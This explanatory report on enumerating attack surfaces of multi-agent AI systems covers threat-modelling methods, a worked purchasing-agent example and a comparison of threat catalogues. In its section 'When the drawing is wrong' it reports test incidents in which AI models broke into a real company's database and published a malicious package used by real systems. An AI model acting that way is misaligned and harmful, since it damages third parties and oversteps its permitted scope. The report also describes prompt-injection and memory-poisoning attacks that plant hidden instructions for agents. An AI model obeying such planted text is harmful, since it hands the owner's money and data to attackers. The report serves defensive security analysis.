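# Attack surfaces of multi-agent autonomous systems: how to classify and enumerate them

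## What an attack surface is and how threat modelling works

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points where someone can put data into it, take data out of it or trigger an action against its owner's interest. Threat modelling means examining a system's design to find those points and work out what an attacker could do with them, ideally before anyone builds it. Security engineers developed both ideas for ordinary software and now apply them to multi-agent autonomous systems, which are groups of AI agents that plan, use tools, exchange messages and often learn from what they do.

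### The terms, in a web shop

A small web shop, for example, has a website where customers search for goods, pay and write reviews. Staff use a separate admin page to answer complaints and issue refunds. Both programs read and write the same database and send requests to an outside payment service.

Each place where data or requests enter or leave is a surface: the search box, the review form, the staff login, the connection to the payment service. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places these points on the boundary of "a system, a system element, or an environment". The database is a system element, so it has its own attack surface even though no customer connects to it directly.

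A vulnerability is a flaw that makes a surface useful to an attacker. For example, the review form might accept program code as well as text, and the admin page might run any code in a review. A threat is a specific way an attacker could use a surface to cause a specific harm, such as posting a review whose code issues a refund when a staff member opens it. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a memo for Microsoft's product teams, defines a threat more broadly, as any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that could have an undesirable effect on the system. The narrower definition works better for listing threats because every entry then includes a surface and a harm.

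The booby-trapped review travels from the review form to the database, then to the admin page, where it triggers a refund request to the payment service, and this chain of steps is called an attack path. Kohnfelder and Garg described attacks like this, in which one minor break-in leads to another, and warned that a whole system is typically no more secure than its weakest link.

A trust boundary is a line in the system across which data and requests should not be trusted without a check. One obviously runs between the customers' browsers and the website. The shop's developers probably didn't draw one between the database and the admin page, since both belong to the shop, and the attack gets through there. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft guide by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, calls trust boundaries "perhaps the most subjective of all" the things an analyst has to draw.

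### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote that guide, later organised threat modelling around four questions, asked in order. The first two are "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" The third asks how the team will respond to those problems, and the fourth asks whether it did a good job. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends the exact wording. "What are we working on?" is deliberately narrower than "What are we building?", which can lead a team to reopen everything it has already built. If the shop is adding reviews, the answer is the review form, the database and whoever reads the reviews. "What can go wrong?" avoids arguments about what counts as a threat. The third question is broad enough to include accepting a risk, transferring it to someone else or dropping the feature, as well as fixing the problem.

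The fourth question began as a fairly mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find any threats, did we file the bugs?) and grew to include whether the work was worth the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners, asks whether we did a "good enough" job. Shostack sees the benefit of this wording for beginners but objects that "good enough" is hard to define. Listing an attack surface mostly helps answer the first two questions. The fourth is harder to answer because a list doesn't show what is missing from it, and Hernan and colleagues admitted in 2006 that there were no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model.

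### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Analysts usually answer "what are we working on?" with a data-flow diagram. In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trace these diagrams to software engineering and system analysis. A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), outside parties (people, or code the owner does not control) and the data flows between them. Security engineers later added trust boundaries. The shop's diagram has two processes (the website and the admin page), one store (the database) and three outside parties (the customers, the staff and the payment service). Six two-way connections join these elements. Each arrow runs one way, so there are twelve flows.

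Simply drawing the diagram can reveal problems. Hernan and colleagues use the example of an invented company that collects accounting files from its sales force and analyses them on a server. In their initial diagram, data went into the analysis database and nobody read it. The customer had not mentioned any readers, but somebody has to read the results, and every reader is a way for data to get out. They also redrew the salespeople's machines as outside parties, because an attacker sitting at one need not use the company's software or follow its protocols.

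STRIDE is the best-known aid for answering "what can go wrong?" It is a checklist of six threat categories that Kohnfelder and Garg set out in their memo. Each category is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. The memo ran in an internal Microsoft journal, and the public could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

| Category | Property that fails | Example in the web shop |
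|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in to the admin page with a stolen staff password |
| Tampering | Integrity | A customer alters the price in an order before it reaches the website |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee refunds a friend and denies it, and no log shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer changes the order number in a web address and sees a stranger's order |
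| Denial of service | Availability | A script sends so many searches that the website stops answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer's account reaches the refund function reserved for staff |

In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, all six categories apply to processes, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to flows and stores, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties. The analyst examines and marks each pairing of an element with a category, called a cell. The shop has 2 × 6 cells for its processes, 1 × 3 for its store, 12 × 3 for its flows and 3 × 2 for its outside parties, or 57 in all. In *Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods, Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) say STRIDE's main problem is that this number grows rapidly as a system gets larger. They also cite a study in which the method produced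 fairly few false alarms but missed many real threats.

Carefully marking 57 cells would not prove that the shop is secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that parts which each resist spoofing will still resist it once joined, and they add that threats often appear only when systems are combined. The hostile review, for example, becomes a threat only when the database is connected to the admin page, because odd text does not harm the database and the page is safe as long as the reviews it displays are.

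### Attack trees, PASTA and LINDDUN

Attack trees, popularised by the security writer Bruce Schneier, work backwards from a harm. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and splits it into subgoals. An attacker needs only one branch of an OR node, so the node costs as much as its cheapest branch, but needs every branch of an AND node, so those costs add up. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes a different one, at $60,000. Beyer (2026) notes in *TRACE* that a tree shows how an attacker could reach a goal, but only if the analyst has already thought of that goal.

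The security consultant Tony UcedaVélez developed PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, and presented it at a conference in 2012 under the title *Real World Threat Modeling Using the PASTA Methodology*. Its seven stages run from a company's business objectives to the business impact of an attack. It relies on attacks seen in the real world, and *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course chapter, notes that the analyst can therefore miss threats specific to the design being analysed.

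LINDDUN is a method for modelling privacy threats, and it uses a diagram similar to the one STRIDE uses for security. *A privacy threat analysis framework* (Deng, Wuyts and colleagues, 2010) introduced it. The name stands for seven threats: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. LINDDUN treats non-repudiation as a threat, although STRIDE is meant to protect it. For example, a shop wants proof of who ordered what, but a customer may have good reason not to want that proof to exist.

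### Kinds and instances

STRIDE and LINDDUN are classifications. They set out which kinds of threat exist, as does a catalogue, which is a published list of threats or failure modes. None of these records that this shop's admin page runs code from reviews. Finding that takes enumeration, which means listing the instances in one particular system, and it requires working patiently through the diagram. A team can easily do either classification or enumeration and believe it has done both. For example, it may adopt a good catalogue without ever looking at its own admin page. If it lists threats without any classification, it will find only what its members "happen to remember at the time", as Hernan and colleagues put it.

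Threat-modelling methods and threat catalogues are usually judged by coverage, the share of threats on a reference list that they identify. A score of 100 per cent means only that they identified every threat on the list, and a short list may omit many threats.

### Agents, and groups of agents

Suppose the shop now uses an agent to handle complaints. An agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions, uses tools and acts on the results. The model picks each step while the program runs, whereas in the shop's older software a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a body that publishes software-security advice, lists planning, memory and tool use as typical capabilities of an agent. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The complaints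 agent reads e-mails, looks up orders and issues refunds. Developers often connect agents to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

As complaints increase, the shop splits the work among several agents. An orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, sends order queries to one agent and refunds to another. A second standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), covers the messages between them. OWASP treats this architecture as similar to a single agent's, except for communication between agents and, optionally, a coordinating agent. With these additions, each agent acts on text that another model wrote, perhaps after reading a stranger's e-mail. When one agent delegates a task to another, it often passes on permissions too, so the refund agent spends money for a customer it has had no contact with. If the agents share a memory, a note that one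 of them writes today can affect what the others do next month.

Agents may also learn. The developer can retrain the model on past complaints, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The agent can save memories, such as a note that a certain courier loses parcels, and skills, which are procedures or pieces of code that worked once and that it will reuse. It can also rewrite its prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each task. Saved memories and skills sit in a persistent store, which is anything an agent writes that later sessions or other agents read. An adaptive system is one whose memory, skills, prompts, weights or membership change through its own operation.

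### How an agent goes wrong on someone else's behalf

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a customer's e-mail about a broken kettle might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund every order on the account. A human employee would not see the instruction or would ignore it, but an agent may issue the refunds. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and showed that it worked on real products. Text on a web page that a human visitor could not see could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had it read the page.

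Prompt injection works because language models have no built-in way to mark text as data rather than instructions, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including both the shop's instructions and the customer's e-mail. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Developers fixed it by marking such text as data, which the database never executes. Because language models lack an equivalent, David C expects that developers may never fully stop prompt injection the way they stopped SQL injection.

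The effect of an injection may end with the conversation. Memory poisoning makes it last by planting false or hostile content in a persistent store, where it affects later behaviour. For example, the kettle e-mail might lead the agent to save a note that this customer's refunds need no approval. Greshake and colleagues also anticipated this, describing injections that persist across sessions by copying themselves into memory and injections that spread between applications that share a memory.

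The agent in this story has permission to issue refunds, which the customer lacks. A component that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions by someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer that had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. A user asked it to write some optional output to a file in that directory and gave the name of the company's billing file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler held authority from both the user and the system and had no way to keep the two separate. Hardy could fix this by having each request carry its own permission. David C doubts that a language model allows any such fix, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

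All this strains the classical methods' assumption that the design stays fixed and its components do what their makers built them to do. Kohnfelder and Garg told analysts to identify threats from the product's design, which works if the design still describes the product a month later. An adaptive system may have new memories and skills by then, and perhaps new members. Beyer, writing about companies spread across cloud services, names a related assumption, that a system is behaving correctly if every permission check passes. The refund agent passes every check and still gives the money away. An analysis can also become outdated when the component itself hasn't changed. Hardy insisted that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler one more permission. OWASP concludes that analysts must expand STRIDE and PASTA, or map them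 to AI vulnerabilities, before relying on them for these systems.

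## Setting the scope and drawing the system

Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", is harder to answer for a group of agents than for a web shop. Agents act on each other's text, keep what they learn and may create further agents, so an analyst who draws only the intended design will miss parts of the system. The analyst can start by naming what needs protecting and who might attack it, then list the components, and finally draw how they connect.

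In an invented example, a company buys its supplies through four agents. The orchestrator (O) receives purchase requests from a human approver (H) and divides up the work. The mail reader (R) reads everything that senders (E) mail to the purchasing mailbox, reports to O and saves supplier details in a shared memory (M). The buyer (B) looks up products on the web (W), negotiates with a supplier's agent (S) and pays through a payment service (P). B saves buying methods that work as skills in a skill library (K). The auditor (A) checks the purchases that O reports to it and grades the skills B used, and the library keeps only skills with good grades. A grades skills by their results and never reads them. H, E, W, S and P are outside parties.

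### What needs protecting

Microsoft's advice on threat modelling for AI is to "start with assets, not attacks", where an asset is anything the owner wants to protect. Its general security guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, lists intangible assets such as customer trust as well as tangible ones such as accounting data. For AI systems, Microsoft adds the integrity of instructions and of agents' actions, and warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets like these. It also suggests asking which actions the system should never take. The purchasing company might answer that B must never pay into a bank account that no human has confirmed. A rule like this can serve as the root of an attack tree.

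Some assets are easy to forget. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime environment for agents that change themselves, includes limited resource budgets and the records that people need to explain or undo an operation among its assets. A supplier's agent that keeps B haggling all night runs up the company's model fees even if B buys nothing. Without a log of what R read, nobody can work out which e-mail led to a bad payment. The company's list might therefore include its money, its login credentials, the prices it has negotiated, H's approvals, the contents of M and K, the model budget and the purchase records.

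### Who might attack, and from where

For each outside party, the analyst writes down what it can read, write and control. Anyone with an e-mail address can write to R, but R never replies, so a mail sender reads nothing. A website receives B's searches and controls what B reads next. The supplier's agent reads B's questions and orders, and it can try one argument after another until B accepts one. The payment service controls whether a payment goes through. Someone who has stolen H's account can approve a purchase without tricking anyone.

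Even a mail sender's limited access may be enough for an attack. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), the attacker can only plant text in an outside source that an agent will read, and aims to get malware installed on the user's machine. Only one agent in that study's multi-agent set-up deals with the outside world, whereas O, R and B all do in the purchasing system.

Deciding whether the agents themselves belong on the list of attackers is harder. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, takes the narrower view. It divides the system into eight trust zones, treats flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure "due to mutual trust". This keeps the list short. If the purchasing company applied the same rule with a single boundary around its four agents and two stores, it would examine the 9 flows to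 and from outside parties and skip the other 11.

But an agent can turn hostile without anyone breaking into it. Suppose an e-mail with hidden instructions leads R to save a false bank account for a supplier in M, and B reads it there and pays. The narrow list includes the e-mail's arrival but not R's write to M or B's read from it. A company using that list would probably put all its defences at the mailbox and rely on stopping prompt injection there. David C doubts that developers can ever stop it completely.

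The wider view treats every agent as possibly hostile. In *Agent libOS*, the adversary may control a model's output, tool results, skill text and messages between processes. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence that checks agents' tool calls, does not accept a colleague's message, a skill or a tool description as authorisation, and it ignores a model's own claim that an action is approved. An agent can also do harm without an attacker. *SentinelAgent* (2025) counts badly designed roles and permissions, and the model's own errors, as sources of threats. According to TinyFish, the American agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in four allied countries told organisations in May 2026 to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly".

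The wider view makes the list longer, with all 20 flows instead of 9, and adds more to check at each flow because a hostile agent can do anything its permissions allow. It still seems the better default for agents that spend money and read outsiders' text. The company can save effort by prioritizing the agents instead of leaving some out. R and B come first because they read outsiders' text directly. O mostly reads it after R or B has processed it, and A sees only what O reports.

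In any scope, the analyst has to trust some components and should write down which ones. In *AGATE*, the trusted components are its own checking software, its approval records and the parts of the host computer that protect them. The purchasing company might trust its operating systems and its log server. If an attacker gets into either, the list of attack surfaces is no longer reliable.

### Taking inventory

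The inventory lists everything that could be an attack surface or contain one. OWASP's reference architecture covers most of these: the application, the agents' code, the models, the tools and services, long-term memory, and any document collections the agents search. Microsoft adds the way the software assembles prompts and the points where a human must give approval.

Each tool needs two entries, one for its code and one for its description, because a model chooses a tool by reading its description. An attacker who can edit the description may be able to influence that choice without changing the code.

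Credentials need their own entries too. Agents often log in with machine accounts and keys, which OWASP calls non-human identities. These may lack the session-by-session oversight that human logins get. Where credentials are stored also matters. *MalTool* (2026) notes that an agent's memory, knowledge base and credentials often sit in the same file system, and that a tool the user installs inherits the agent's access to all of them. If B's payment key is in a file next to its skills, any tool B installs can read the key.

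*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes recording the name, version and content hash of each skill in a skill library. A content hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the skill. The record would also include the skill's permissions, the other skills it depends on, how far to trust it and any known flaws.

The last item is anything that can create new agents. B saves skills as code, and a skill that calls a model in a loop and acts on the answers would be a fifth agent that nobody had listed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model what happens when such creations pile up in an organisation. Each month the organisation retires a share δ of its unapproved tools. A share φ of them are agents, each of which creates σ new tools. Apart from what employees add, the stock is multiplied each month by

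1 − δ + σφ

so it grows exponentially once σφ is larger than δ. In their illustration σφ is 0.10. If the organisation retires 5 per cent of the tools a month, the stock grows by 5 per cent a month on its own. If it retires 15 per cent, the stock settles at ten tools per employee. These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model shows only that the rate of finding and retiring such tools matters. It does not show that any organisation has lost control of them.

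### Where the information comes from

No single source gives the whole inventory.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | The intended parts and boundaries | Later changes and misconfigurations |
| Configuration files | Tools an agent can start, even when it is not running | Files in unexpected folders; what the agent did |
| Source code | Possible links between agents, tools and memory | Links made while the program runs; bought-in products |
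| Bills of materials | Declared components and, in newer formats, permissions | Anything nobody declared |
| Run-time traces | What the agents actually did | Paths nobody has used yet; agents without logging |
| Network logs | Connections to model providers | Which program connected; models on the same machine |
| Software inventories | Installed products | Home-made scripts |

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. The established kind, the SBOM, lists software packages, and AI-BOMs add models and data. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that an SBOM may show that an agent uses a browser library but not whether the agent can send an e-mail without approval. Their format records tool permissions, memory, the scope of credentials, approval rules, logging and delegation. On 16 features it scores 14, against 1 for SBOMs and 1.5 for AI-BOMs.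 These scores exaggerate its lead because they chose the features and designed the format to cover most of them, but the older formats do lack fields that it records. They acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

Their format was one of at least four that researchers proposed for agents between March and June 2026. The skill inventory above is another, and Chu (2026) released a third in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. A company that adopts one now may have to convert to another later.

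Source code can reveal parts of a system that nobody declared. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads an agent system's code and works out which agents, prompts, tools and memories it contains and how they connect. The paper compares the program with three existing tools on 100 real projects. One tool listed 3,615 items but no agents. Another found 141 agents but no links between them and their tools. The third found few agents, and nearly all its links joined an agent to its model. *AgentFlow* found 784 agents and 1,008 links. These counts include everything each tool reported, whether or not it was correct, but a list without links is little help in drawing a diagram.

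Wang and colleagues also checked what their program, *AgentFlow*, misses. It looks for cases where text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. They examined 100 agents that had such tools but that *AgentFlow* had not flagged, and found that it should have flagged 9. Typical causes were custom code around a command and tools attached at runtime. *AgentFlow* reads only Python code written with five common frameworks and does not cover finished products such as Claude Code.

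Traces record what happened, but often not why. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have prompted it, and the log entry can look the same in both cases. The paper proposes a fourth format, a graph that connects the fixed parts of a system to its goals, reasoning and actions as it runs. Building this graph requires detailed records, which may not exist. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP keeps no audit trail by default.

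Undeclared agents are the hardest to find. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a scheduled program that compares the systems sending traces with the company's register and adds any unregistered system for review. The program can find an undeclared agent only if the agent sends traces to a service the program watches, and a script an employee wrote probably won't.

Canale and Soulis looked for undeclared agents on Windows computers. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left evidence in all six places they examined, from installation records to usage history. A short Python agent left only two signs, a connection to a model provider and a command shell it had opened. Rules based only on this kind of behaviour also flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things while connected to an ordinary service. Their detector also identifies the service at the other end of the connection.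 In a test with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeated five times on one workstation, it found every agent in most runs and flagged no twins. But it caught an agent that ran only occasionally in about one scan in three, and it missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows. Canale and Soulis consider the test too small to rank detectors, but it does show that a clean scan is weak evidence that no undeclared agents exist.

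The sources are most useful when an analyst compares them. An agent that appears in the traces but not in the bill of materials is undeclared. A tool that appears in a configuration file but never in the traces may have been forgotten but still work.

### Drawing the flows

For agents, the analyst should mark four things that a classical data-flow diagram leaves out: flows that can carry instructions, data stores that outlast a session, permissions that one party passes to another, and learning loops.

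A flow can carry instructions if a language model will read its content, now or later. A learning loop is a circular path along which the results of an agent's work change how it works next time. The purchasing system has 20 flows:

| Flow | What it carries | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| H-O | Purchase requests and approvals | Instructions, permission |
| O-H | Requests for approval, reports | None |
| E-R | E-mails and attachments | Instructions |
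| R-O | Summaries of e-mails | Instructions |
| O-B | A purchase task with a spending limit | Instructions, permission |
| B-O | Offers and results | Instructions, loop |
| B-W | Searches and page requests | None |
| W-B | Web pages | Instructions |
| B-S | Questions and orders | Instructions |
| S-B | Offers and replies | Instructions |
| B-P | Payment orders | Permission |
| P-B | Confirmations with a free-text reference | Instructions |
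| O-A | Records of purchases | Instructions, loop |
| A-O | Audit findings | Instructions |
| R-M | Supplier details from e-mails | Instructions, store |
| M-O | Saved supplier details | Instructions, store |
| M-B | Saved supplier details | Instructions, store |
| B-K | New skills | Instructions, store, loop |
| K-B | Saved skills | Instructions, store, loop |
| A-K | Grades that decide which skills stay | Store, loop |

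Sixteen of the 20 flows can carry instructions, because almost everything in this system is text that a model might follow. Even a payment confirmation can carry them, because the payee may be able to write the payment reference.

Drawing M and K separately from the agents also matters. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a model with its tools and a memory module. That definition works for private memory, but if the analyst drew M inside R, the diagram would no longer show the path from R to B.

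The permission marks trace H's approval from O to B to P. P receives a payment order with B's credentials and has no contact with H, so it cannot check whether H approved it. *AgentFlow* represents an approval rule as a separate point on the path between an agent and a tool, which makes it easy to see whether a path bypasses the rule. The purchasing system has no such point on B-P, so B could be a confused deputy.

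The system has two learning loops. In the short one, B saves skills in K and reuses them. In the longer one, B uses a skill and reports the result to O, O reports it to A, and A's grade decides whether B will find the skill in K next time. Anyone who can influence B's reports may therefore influence which skills stay in K. M also changes through use, but it is not part of a loop, because R takes in only e-mails and nothing the other agents do comes back to R.

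The analyst draws trust boundaries last. *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 TROOPERS conference talk, suggests separate zones for input, tools, memory and messages between agents, with a boundary wherever something passes from one zone to another. The talk describes a drawing without these zones as merely a component diagram. MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, a guide to modelling an agent system in 30 minutes, asks the analyst to write down what crosses each boundary and which controls are already there. For R-M, the company would have to write that supplier details cross the boundary and that there are no controls.

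### Links that nobody drew

A group of n agents has n(n − 1) possible one-way links, because each agent could send something to every other. The purchasing system's four agents have 4 × 3 = 12 possible links and use five of them: R-O, O-B, B-O, O-A and A-O. A fifth agent would add eight possible links, for a total of 5 × 4 = 20. MAESTRO's *Overview* says that the attack surface grows "combinatorially, not linearly" with the number of components. The number of possible links between pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, which is fast enough to make checking them by hand tedious.

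The seven unused links are worth checking because leaving a link out of the drawing does not block it. If all four agents run on one network and accept messages from any program on it, R can write to B directly, even if the design documents show no link between them. Blocking the direct link may still leave an indirect route open. For example, R can reach B by leaving a note in M.

### When the drawing is wrong

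Anthropic tests its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents, comprising seven test runs, in exercises that one outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

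In one exercise, the simulated target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

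Anthropic's first report on the matter, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner and stated that neither side had known about it. A diagram of the test as they understood it would not have included the internet as an outside party, so it would have shown no flow to PyPI or to a real company. A team could have examined every part of that diagram without finding the problem.

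The mistake was also in the prompts, and the models relied on it. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, so a model that had reached a real company had to judge from the false statement about the internet and whatever evidence it found. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In reruns from points in the original transcript, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that the target was real was unambiguous. A correct diagram would not have fixed these faults in the models, but Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

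Anthropic's first search for further cases covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because its inventory left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic named two checks that could have exposed the open connection sooner: testing every possible route to the internet before the exercises, and watching the logs during them. The purchasing company can run the same checks on its 20 flows. An engineer on the machine that runs R, for instance, can try to open a web page, contact the payment service and write to the skill library. All three attempts should fail. If one succeeds, the company has to block that route or add it to the diagram.

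## Choosing a classification: the published catalogues compared

Once the analyst has documented the purchasing system, they can ask what might go wrong at each part. Most people start from a published catalogue, and by late 2026 many are available. Some catalogues divide threats by the part of the system under attack and others by what the attacker does. Microsoft's catalogue draws on failures that its own testers caused.

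One case of memory poisoning is enough to compare the catalogues. In this case, a stranger posing as a supplier sends a false bank account in an e-mail, R saves it in the shared memory M, and B pays it weeks later.

### Four tests

A classification should pass four tests. Its classes should not overlap, or a team will count one threat twice. Together, the classes should cover every threat. Two analysts working separately should put the same threat in the same class, or teams can't compare this year's list with last year's. A team should also be able to tell from a threat's class where a defence could go.

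These aims conflict to some extent. A class called "other" guarantees that nothing is left out, but it doesn't indicate where to put a defence. STRIDE's "tampering" identifies the kind of damage but not its location, which the analyst has to find in the diagram.

### MAESTRO

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each (Huang, 2025, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*).

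| Layer | Contents | Threats listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI models | 6 | A hidden trigger in a model |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document search | 6 | Changes to stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | 6 | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | 6 | A break-in that spreads between machines |
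| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | 6 | False data that hides an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | 7 | An attacker takes over a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents in use, and the markets for them | 13 | A hostile agent poses as a real service |

The analyst assigns the system's components to layers, goes through the threats listed for each layer, looks for attacks that cross layers, ranks the results, plans defences and keeps monitoring. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an attacker breaks into the servers (layer 4), plants false data in an agent's store (layer 2) and so corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1).

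MAESTRO is most useful for reminding a team of parts of the system it tends to forget. The purchasing company might not think of the auditor's grades as a target, but layer 5 includes the manipulation of evaluation metrics. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that also hosts Huang's article, makes a stronger case for MAESTRO. It describes TITO, a program that scans code for threats. Using labels based on STRIDE, TITO flagged a database query as a possible SQL injection. It did not detect that a language model had supplied the query's parameters, or that these came from user input that had crossed three trust boundaries without validation. TITO's makers credit the MAESTRO labels with exposing such cases, but they are describing their own product, and a layer label alone does not trace the path that TITO had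 missed.

The layers overlap. Denial of service appears in four of them, poisoned training data in layers 1 and 2, and supply-chain attacks in layer 3 and again among the cross-layer threats. Messages between agents have no layer of their own. Huang covers attacks on them in a separate discussion of common designs for agent systems, so an analyst who reads only the seven layers' threat lists could overlook O-B and R-O.

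The false bank account fits best in layer 2, as a change to stored data. But R has permission to write to M, so nobody has broken into the database. The payment looks more like tool misuse, which is in layer 7.

A draft second version, the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), was issued for open review on 22 June. It has ten layers in three domains, and governance, safety, monitoring and identity management become layers that cut across the others. This may suit them, since every part of a system needs monitoring, but a threat to the monitoring of M could belong to two layers by design. A company that labels its threats with layer numbers should record which version it used.

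### The Layered Attack Surface Model

Chu also uses seven layers but adds a second question: how much time passes between planting an attack and the harm? The answer can be one of four classes:

- **Instant:** the harm comes within the same call to the model.
- **Session:** it comes later in the same session.
- **Cross-session:** the attacker's content goes into persistent memory and does its harm in a later session.
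- **Open-ended:** sessions set no limit. Either the payload sits in the model's weights or another supplied component until a trigger appears, or there is no payload and the agent's behaviour drifts as biased experience builds up.

Seven layers and four classes make a grid of 28 cells. To fill it, Chu searched for papers from January 2021 to April 2026, found 1,634 records and kept 116. Some papers belong in several cells, so there are 144 placements. In the table below, a dagger marks a cell for which Chu found no published defence.

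| Layer | What it takes on trust | Instant | Session | Cross-session | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The model's weights and safety training | 13 | 9† | 4† | 6† |
| 2. Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | Whatever the agent retrieves | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Tool execution | The output of tools | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3† |
| 5. Coordination | Messages from other agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1† |
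| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | 8 | 3 | 1† | 0† |
| 7. Governance | Logs as a true record of what the agent intended | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The time classes are the model's best feature. In one of Chu's examples, a customer sends a help-desk agent a PDF containing microscopic text that tells the agent to remember that a certain user's refunds above $500 need no check. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Each session looks routine in its own log. An analyst who labels this attack "memory, cross-session" can see at once that checking sessions one at a time will not catch it. The false bank account belongs in the same cell.

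The layers also help place defences. Chu compares two real cases that, in Chu's reading, would both fall under insecure plug-ins in an older OWASP list. In one, a malicious e-mail tool, Postmark MCP, secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In the other, text in project files could make the coding assistant GitHub Copilot run commands. Chu puts the e-mail tool in the ecosystem layer, where the defence is to verify a tool before loading it, and Copilot in the tool layer, where the defence is to isolate what the agent runs.

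#### What the counts show

The six cells where the top three layers meet the two slowest classes hold 9 of the 144 placements, or 6.3 per cent. If the placements were spread evenly across all cells, these six would hold about 31. Chu concludes that researchers neglect this zone although its threats are the most severe.

The survey doesn't score severity, so that part of the conclusion is a judgement. The neglect is also less special than it looks. The top three layers have 38 placements in all, and the two slow classes have 39. If layer and speed were unrelated, the zone would be expected to hold

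38 × 39 / 144 ≈ 10

placements, and it holds 9. Researchers do pay less attention to the upper layers and to slow attacks, but the numbers show no extra neglect of the two in combination.

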